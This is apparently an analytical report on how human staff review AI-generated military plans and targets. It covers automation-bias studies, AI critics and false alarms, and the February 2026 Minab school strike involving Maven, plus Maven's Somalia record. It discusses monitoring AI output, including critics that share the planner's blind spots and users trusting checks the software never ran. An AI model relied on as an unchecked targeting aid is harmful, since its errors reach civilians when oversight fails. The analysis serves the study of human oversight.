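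Staff reviewing a military plan have a harder task than any of these groups, because they cannot tell by looking at the plan how many people it will kill. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could find the answer by comparing the picture with a guide. Australian researchers found that AI labels on a screen did not significantly affect simulated decisions about whether to shoot, at least in simple situations where people trusted their own eyes (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). The aircraft test also covered only advice that was wrong, whereas language models often fail by leaving something out.

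Errors are also rarer in practice than in these experiments, which may make people less watchful. About half of the advice in the aircraft test was wrong. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work.

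These differences mostly suggest that a busy staff would miss more errors than the cadets did, but staff officers know their subject, can consult one another and may have hours instead of seconds. The 8.3% for cadets is therefore a poor estimate of how often a staff would accept a faulty plan.

### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

Explaining the advice to reviewers has had mixed results. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether it was right or wrong, so accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong. In the Israeli experiment, more detailed information closed the gap in approvals between the AI system and human officers. Trust in the system also rose, but the experiment did not measure whether decisions improved.

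*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem alone. A dated photograph of a bridge meets this condition because an officer can check it in seconds, but a paragraph explaining why a plan will cause 40 casualties does not if the officer can check it only by redoing the estimate. The paper also cites a data-analysis tool that made users better at verifying results by splitting its work into steps and assumptions they could edit.

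In at least one experiment, people classified images more accurately when they were shown how uncertain a program was. The experiment, by Cresswell and colleagues, used conformal prediction, in which the program lists every answer it cannot confidently rule out, so the list is longer when the program is less certain. Kornowicz (2024) cites it in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, along with a study by Ma and colleagues in which over-reliance fell when people saw a recommendation only if the AI was more likely than they were to be right about that case.

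Such displays have to match the system's real accuracy. In the aircraft test, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. That adviser was no more accurate, because the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, but the cadets had responded sensibly to the description. A supplier's claim about a planning tool could increase reliance in the same way.

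### Deciding first, and arguing against the advice

Another remedy is to make people commit to a judgment before they see the machine's. *AI Watchdog* reports that such interventions, known as cognitive forcing, reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations in one-off decisions. But three versions failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

Reducing over-reliance on machine advice does not always improve decisions. Kornowicz reports that when Buçinca and colleagues made people request the advice or wait for it, over-reliance fell but performance was no better than with ordinary explained advice. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who decided first made less use of AI advice, even though it was more accurate than they were. The aircraft participants and the pathologists also answered before seeing any advice, so their error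 rates already include the benefit of deciding first. People who see a finished plan first might accept more errors.

A staff that wrote its own plan before reading the software's would lose most of the time the software saves. It could instead spend five minutes writing down the losses it expects and the three most serious risks. If the software's plan then predicts half those losses or omits one of those risks, the staff knows which part of the plan to check.

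Making people think of reasons the advice might be wrong has also reduced over-reliance, compared with standard explanations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites this result and adds that people often found the most effective interventions frustrating or cumbersome. Officers short of time may skip a step they dislike.

An AI could supply the objections instead. One reason to want this is that chatbots may normally do the opposite. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* describes a Princeton paper in which conversations with a popular chatbot made people more confident but brought them no closer to the truth. But reading an objection is easier than thinking of one, so the benefit of the exercise may not carry over. An AI instructed to object will also object to good plans. To show that it improves accuracy,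 a trial would have to count how many good plans people abandon as well as how many bad ones they catch.

### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes dropping the machine's recommendation. In his alternative, which he calls "evaluative AI", the program may narrow the options, but then gives evidence for and against whichever one the person wants to examine.

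Le and colleagues built a version that measures how strongly a piece of evidence x supports a hypothesis h:

weight of evidence = log [P(x | h) ÷ P(x | not h)].

The weight of evidence is positive when the evidence supports the hypothesis and negative when it counts against it. Suppose a photograph showing an intact bridge is 90% likely if the bridge stands and 30% likely if it doesn't, perhaps because the picture could be old. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the weight is the natural log of 3, or about 1.1. If the staff previously put the chance that the bridge stands at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, the photograph raises the odds to 12 to 1, or about 92%.

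In two experiments, Le and colleagues asked online volunteers to judge whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. Some saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it, some saw only that evidence, and some saw the evidence for and against all three prices with no prediction. The last group made more accurate decisions than the others. They were less likely than people who saw the prediction to choose the AI's answer when it was wrong, but also slightly less likely to choose it when it was right.

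Kornowicz got a less encouraging result. His participants used 20 facts about each of four people to estimate the chance that the person earned more than the median income. He compared five groups, including one without AI and one that could click to see evidence for and against. Access to this evidence did not significantly improve accuracy, and participants used it only superficially. They had to ask for the evidence, while Le and colleagues displayed it from the start, which may explain part of the difference. Because each participant made only four estimates, the study could also have missed a small benefit.

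For military plans, this format would at least stop the software from putting one option at the top of the page, but it would not show reviewers a cost that the software had missed.

### What happens when the number of plans doubles

Suppose 3% of plans contain a serious hidden error and a reviewer catches half of these errors. Then 1.5% of all plans pass review with a serious error. If software doubles the number of plans and the staff has no extra time, each plan gets half as much attention.

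The effect on the catch rate depends on how people find errors. As a simple model, suppose that ten minutes of reading gives a 50% chance of finding an error, and that every minute is equally productive. The catch rate after t minutes is then 1 − 0.5^(t/10). With 1,000 minutes of staff time, the results are:

| Plans | Minutes per plan | Errors caught | Plans with an error | Faulty plans that pass |
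|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 50% | 3 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 5 | 29% | 6 | 4.2 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 16% | 12 | 10.1 |

Doubling the number of plans nearly triples the number of faulty ones that pass review. If errors occur independently, the chance of passing at least one faulty plan rises from 78% to 99%. Errors matter most when they make a plan look easier to carry out, as when a simulator lets tanks cross a marsh, because the commander is likely to prefer the faulty plan.

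The staff could rank the plans first and spend 100 minutes on each of the best ten. The model's prediction that reviewers would then catch nearly every error is too optimistic, because a reviewer who does not know that the ground is marshy may never find a mistake about it, however long they read.

Better software can let more errors through if it makes reviewers careless. If 6% of plans are faulty and reviewers catch 80% of those, 1.2% of all plans pass with an error. If better software lowers the faulty share to 3% but reviewers then catch only half, 1.5% pass with an error.

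### AI critics and false alarms

An AI critic could read every plan and flag the suspicious ones for the staff. Suppose it flags 80% of faulty plans and 10% of sound ones. If three of 100 plans are faulty, it flags an average of 2.4 faulty plans and 9.7 sound ones. The staff then has about 12 plans to examine instead of 100, so it can spend more than 80 minutes on each. But about four in five flags are false alarms, and an average of 0.6 faulty plans go unflagged.

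If reviewers confirm 90% of the real faults among the flagged plans, about 0.8 faulty plans pass, compared with 1.5 if they read every plan themselves without the critic. If false alarms lead them to dismiss half of those faults, 1.8 pass. The number of faulty plans that pass therefore depends on how reviewers respond to the critic as well as on its accuracy.

The grading of MA-Bench, the mission-analysis benchmark, suggests that false alarms could be common. If the human planners who graded the same sample were right, at least 12 of the roughly 19 mistakes the AI grader flagged were false alarms. A critic in a headquarters would also lack the grader's list of mistakes to look for.

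If the same model is both planner and critic, the critic is likely to share the planner's mistakes. Suppose that a critic catches 80% of the errors people plant in test plans but only 30% of the errors its own model makes. It then leaves an average of 2.1 of the three faulty plans unflagged. Even if reviewers handle every flag perfectly, more faulty plans pass than with no critic, unless the staff also reads the unflagged plans.

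Developers should test a critic model on mistakes that the planning model actually made. A critic from another company may have different weaknesses, but it can still share the planning model's mistake if both were given the same outdated report. A critic with different information, such as a newer map, could catch that mistake.

### Do officers distrust the software or defer to it?

Some research suggests that military personnel are cautious about machine advice. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that US service members questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal opponent. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and found that their trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on its technical features, the operation and the oversight. Distrust can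 also contribute to fatal errors. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

Others expect commanders to defer to machine advice. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* argues that AI presents statistical predictions so confidently that they seem authoritative, and that fear of the legal and career consequences of a wrong choice strengthens the effect. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents with Patriot missiles in 2003 that killed three people. The missiles' automated tracking and identification systems had failed, and established practice favoured the automated settings.

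The best-known testimony that human reviewers defer to machine advice comes from Gaza. GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) recounts +972's reporting on Lavender, an Israeli targeting system. One intelligence officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each proposed target and called himself a "stamp of approval". Sources said the system had identified as many as 37,000 people, and that an internal assessment found about one in ten identifications wrong. The Israeli military disputes this account. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the claim that checks lasted seconds was probably incorrect and attribute the results to the level of confidence that commanders accepted.

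Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. An officer who distrusts the software may still approve its suggestions if commanders expect a certain number of targets and allow no time for longer checks. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) warns that large numbers of targets endanger careful review. The Israeli experiment measured responses to individual strike scenarios, so its finding that people distrust the software does not rule out that they would defer to it under a heavy workload.

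### Losing the skill to check

The evidence so far concerns people who learned their work largely without AI. Officers who rarely plan without AI may become worse at finding its mistakes. Defense One reports research suggesting that relying on AI for a task can weaken a person's ability to do it. In a January paper, researchers at Wharton found that users of language models spent less and less time checking the results and sometimes followed the AI even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on future capabilities, told Defense One that officers need to be able to criticise AI output. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring the effects of AI on its users.

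None of this research measures how a staff's planning changes over years of using AI, but even a moderate decline would matter. If the catch rate in the earlier example fell from 50% to 40%, the share of plans that pass with a hidden error would rise from 1.5% to 1.8%. The staff would not notice the increase, because it would not know about the errors it had missed.

A headquarters could measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting faulty plans among the real ones during exercises and counting how many they find. It would need a fairly large number of planted errors for a precise estimate. If reviewers find 10 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%, while finding 50 of 100 would narrow the range to about 40% to 60%. The planted errors should include harmful consequences left out of the estimates as well as false statements. Some should come from real plans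 that failed, because people can invent only the kinds of errors they already know about.

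## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful armed force, and the US still listed the site as military in its targeting records. A headquarters could test its reviewers on this real failure, because satellite images had shown signs of the error for years.

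The fullest public account is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. It relies mainly on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. Outsiders can't question these officials, who may have reasons to blame the software, the staff cuts or another office.

### What is known, and from whom

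The missiles were almost certainly American. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, notes that only the United States fires Tomahawks in this war, and that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran, and said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. In March, ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) stated that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility, but it was relaying a preliminary internal finding.

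Counts of the dead range from 155 to more than 175. Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156, although the categories he listed add up to 155. Independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children.

In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) describes this as intentional targeting of the school building. But whoever aimed at the building may not have known it was a school.

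The mission based its finding on recklessness. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes the mission's view that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and attacked anyway. Outsiders cannot easily establish what the attackers knew. In UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), the mission's chair, Sara Hossain, says her team could not enter Iran. The team had 73 witnesses for a report that also covered Iran's killing of protesters. Shalev reports that the team wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. The State Department later said it gave the findings no credibility.

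The officials said that some personnel expected the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and planning software, to flag outdated intelligence. If those staff believed that the software had checked the site, they may have been careless rather than reckless. A commander who knew that nobody had checked the site would have less of an excuse.

The Pentagon could resolve much of this by publishing its report, which officials said had been nearly complete for several months by September. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress had called for its release. That month, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited CNN's reporting that the military had also delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike. About nine months into the war, the Pentagon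 still had not announced its results, according to *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?* (2026), in which the Iranian outlet AhlulBayt News Agency summarized a Newsweek analysis.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The evidence for each step of the error varies in strength:

| When | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| By 2017 | Walls and separate entrances divide the school from the base | Commercial satellite images |
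| 2018 | Painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings are visible | A commercial satellite image |
| 2019 | An analyst notes changes at the site in a system with no link to the main targeting database | Bloomberg's reporting |
| February 2026 | The site enters Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility and becomes a first-day target | Unnamed officials |
| February 2026 | Nobody from the civilian-harm team reviews the site | Unnamed officials |
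| 28 February 2026 | Missiles hit the school | Physical evidence, the UN mission and Cooper's statement |

The analyst's note may not have said that the building was a school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says in its headline that the analyst had identified a school, while the Los Angeles Times says only that the analyst logged remarks about modifications to the site. A note identifying a school should have removed the building from the list, while a note about new walls would have been a reason to look again.

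Looking again could have changed the assessment a great deal, because evidence in an ordinary photograph can outweigh a fairly reliable database. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that old database entries are right 95% of the time, so the odds are 19 to 1 that a site listed as military still is. If painted walls, play markings and a separate entrance are together 20 times as likely at a school as at a military building, seeing them changes the odds to 19 to 20, and the chance that the site is military falls to just under half.

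The note did not reach the people choosing targets, apparently because it was in the wrong system. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs both the main database, MIDB, and its intended replacement, MARS. The Decoder reports that the move from MIDB to MARS had fallen behind schedule, and that the agency did not directly address the delay when Bloomberg asked about it. A faster move would have helped only if someone had also transferred the note and acted on it.

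Haste then made staff less likely to find the mistake. The administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that, with Maven, staff did much of the work on target lists in several minutes instead of hours. But the record had been wrong since about 2017, long before this rush, and a slower staff using it could also have approved the strike.

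The UN mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, whereas officials cited by Bloomberg described an old classification that nobody had corrected. Both could be true, because a report of a commander at a supposed naval headquarters would have seemed to confirm the old entry. But if the report existed, the staff had a recent source to check as well as an old one, and correcting the database might not have been enough to stop the strike.

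### Why a perfect blast calculation would have failed

In the US method for estimating collateral damage, analysts multiply the floor area a weapon affects by a population density for that type of building. Take a two-storey building with 10,000 square feet of floor, entirely inside the inner half of the weapon's radius, and assume that a school holds 15 people per 1,000 square feet by day. The estimate is

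(10,000 ÷ 1,000) × 15 × 1.0 = 150 casualties.

If the database lists the same building as a naval headquarters with only military staff inside, the estimate of civilian casualties is zero, even though the walls, the missile and the blast are the same in both calculations.

A better model of the blast cannot correct the estimate of zero, because the estimate leaves out the chance that the identification is wrong, as in the earlier example of six supposed fighters. With 150 people in the building, even a 1% chance of error gives an expected toll of 1.5.

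More accurate missiles wouldn't have helped either, because the missiles apparently hit the building that the planners had chosen. As a safeguard for schools, the US method lets an analyst restrict an attack to nighttime, when a school is usually empty, but the analyst has to know that the building is a school. The missiles hit on a Saturday, an ordinary school day in Iran, while six-year-olds were in class.

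### What Maven and Claude did in the campaign

Maven combines more than 150 data sources, and commanders use it for work ranging from choosing targets to directing operations. Officials told Bloomberg that it sat between incoming intelligence and the later stages of human review. Brian Hudson writes in a commentary for Foreign Policy in Focus that it supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. If the listed use of one target in 1,000 were wrong, 13,500 strikes on separate targets would include 13 or 14 such mistakes.

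Maven also gave staff access to Anthropic's Claude. According to Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026), Iran's envoy told the UN Security Council on 24 November that published reports described US forces using the two systems on 28 February to analyse intelligence, identify and rank targets, and provide coordinates. Iran is a party to the war, and its statement added no evidence to those reports.

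The strike came days after a public dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes speculation that Claude might share the blame. These accounts do not establish whether Claude handled the Minab entry. If it did, it could have ranked the site as the commander wanted and still recommended a school, because a building recorded as a headquarters of the Guard's navy would belong high on a list meant to paralyse Iran's forces.

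A count of targets destroyed is also a poor measure of a campaign's wider consequences. According to the Newsweek analysis summarised by AhlulBayt News Agency, Cooper had told the Pentagon by July that the list of targets in Iran was largely exhausted. Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz remained almost closed to oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told Newsweek that leaders had confused the speed and volume of strikes with victory.

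### The warning that staff expected

It is unclear why some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but the expectation gave them a reason to be mildly reassured when no warning appeared. That reassurance is justified only if the software checks the age of every record, and the screen looks the same whether or not it does. This differs from the usual form of automation bias, in which people rely on a system's advice, because the staff apparently relied on a check that had never taken place.

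Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Users may therefore have misunderstood what they had bought, even if Palantir is right about its legal duties. Labeling each target with what the software had checked and when a person had last reviewed the record might have prevented such a misunderstanding.

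After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and for anything that would disqualify the target. One person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many, how many were real errors, or how many errors it had missed.

Like any AI critic, the function needs information that the original record lacks. It could have found the 2019 note only if someone had connected it to the system that held the note. The Decoder reports a proposal to supply outside information by automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and having people review any mismatch. The review would be manageable. If the comparison raised false alarms on 5% of 1,000 targets, staff would have 50 to examine, which would take about eight hours at ten minutes each.

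The Pentagon could test the function on the target list as it stood on 27 February by counting the wrong entries it finds other than the school, and checking its results against a sample of sites that human analysts had examined without its help. Flagging the school would prove little, because the developers knew about Minab when they wrote the software, much as Dupuy knew the Gulf War's result when he revised his forecast.

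### Fewer reviewers and faster adoption

After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration built up Pentagon teams to prevent civilian harm. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes the resulting strategy, which began in 2022 and called for planners to map where civilians were in real time and analyse the risks in depth before an attack. The Trump administration ended the program in 2025, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "lethality" a priority.

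People with direct knowledge of the cuts told Bloomberg that several teams had lost about 90% of their staff, leaving fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Reviews by these teams were optional but had become routine. The officials in the inquiry said commanders had also chosen not to involve the team in planning.

Checking 1,000 targets at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, so one person could not have done it. Ten people could finish in about 17 hours each, or two long days, although ten minutes may be too short to notice that a military compound now contains a school.

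Current and former officials told Allam that the old policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the previous year. That is plausible for the year as a whole but less certain for Minab, because Bloomberg reported that it is unclear whether the usual checks would have raised doubts about the site. Reviewers might have started from the same database entry, or looked at a recent image and seen the playground.

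Other 2026 policies call for the military to adopt new AI models quickly. Hegseth's AI strategy, issued in January, calls for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 also covers rapid adoption. The wrong entry was years older than these policies, so they cannot have caused it. But they make it harder for staff to know what their software checks, because its behaviour may change with each new model.

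To be 95% confident that a new model misses fewer than 1% of outdated entries, testers need to see it catch about 300 known examples without a miss, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. A computer can rerun those examples whenever the model changes. Finding out how officers respond to the new model's warnings takes longer, and with monthly releases, the next model could arrive before testers finish.

Wilkins, in *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say*, reports that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warned that faster deployment of untested AI could cause excessive civilian harm. Hudson suggests borrowing the "error budget" from software engineering, where operators whose service fails more often than they have agreed to accept release nothing new until they understand the problem. The Pentagon instead moved to make Maven a permanent program while its inquiry into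 Minab was still open. An error budget would work only if the military counted its errors accurately, and its record of overlooking civilian deaths suggests that it would count too few.

### Did AI raise or lower civilian deaths?

Supporters of military AI have long argued that it could protect civilians. CNA published a paper on ways to do this, and *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* in Air & Space Forces Magazine contrasts this hope with the view that software cannot replace professional judgment. Palantir says Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. In principle it could be, since software that compared every target with recent images might have detected the school.

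Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The analysis, which The Intercept published in November with the monitoring group Airwars, concerns an earlier generation of the technology. In December 2017 the military introduced Maven's computer vision, which picks out people and vehicles in drone footage, to operations in Somalia. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, to which the table adds deaths per strike:

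| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from more deaths per strike.

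The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. A few very deadly attacks can also skew the number of deaths per strike.

Shabibi acknowledges that the rules for strikes also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those requirements and let lower-ranking commanders approve attacks. These changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any AI.

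The same comparison in Iraq and Syria could make AI appear to have saved lives. Maven also reached the campaigns there in December 2017, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson cited in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). The battles for Mosul and Raqqa had ended earlier that year, so civilian deaths from US strikes in both countries would probably have fallen with or without Maven.

Maven may still have contributed to the rise in Somalia by finding more targets, which was one of its purposes. If so, greater accuracy might not have been enough to reduce total deaths. With 153 strikes instead of 64, deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58% to keep the total at 25. Maven could therefore have reduced harm per strike, the measure its supporters point to, while increasing total harm, the measure its critics point to.

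During the 2019 US raid in Syria on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike on it. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, who told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim. If his account is true, a correct detection contributed to a wrong decision, because nobody had established who was in the vehicle.

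Early versions of Maven often failed at detection too. Manson reports accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10%, though not specifically for Somalia. Those models are long out of date, so their failures and the Somalia figures are weak evidence about the system the military used in Iran.

Lawfare argues that the Pentagon's process for choosing targets was the problem at Minab, whether or not AI was part of it. Larry Lewis, the researcher on civilian casualties, gives AI a larger role, telling Newsweek that tools like these can speed up and worsen existing errors if nobody reviews their output properly. The error at Minab predated Maven, which supports Lawfare. But the officials' account also supports Lewis, because Maven put the old entry at the top of a list in minutes and some users thought it had checked the entry.

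To measure AI's effect on civilian deaths, researchers would need to know which strikes used it. A military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether AI was used in a specific strike, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). With proper records of its use, researchers could compare strikes with and without AI on similar targets under the same rules. The Iran campaign would be poorly suited to this if Maven supported almost every strike, because there would be hardly any strikes without it to compare. Researchers could instead compare strikes before and after a software change, such as the new re-checking function, if the rules of engagement and the number of human reviewers stayed the same.
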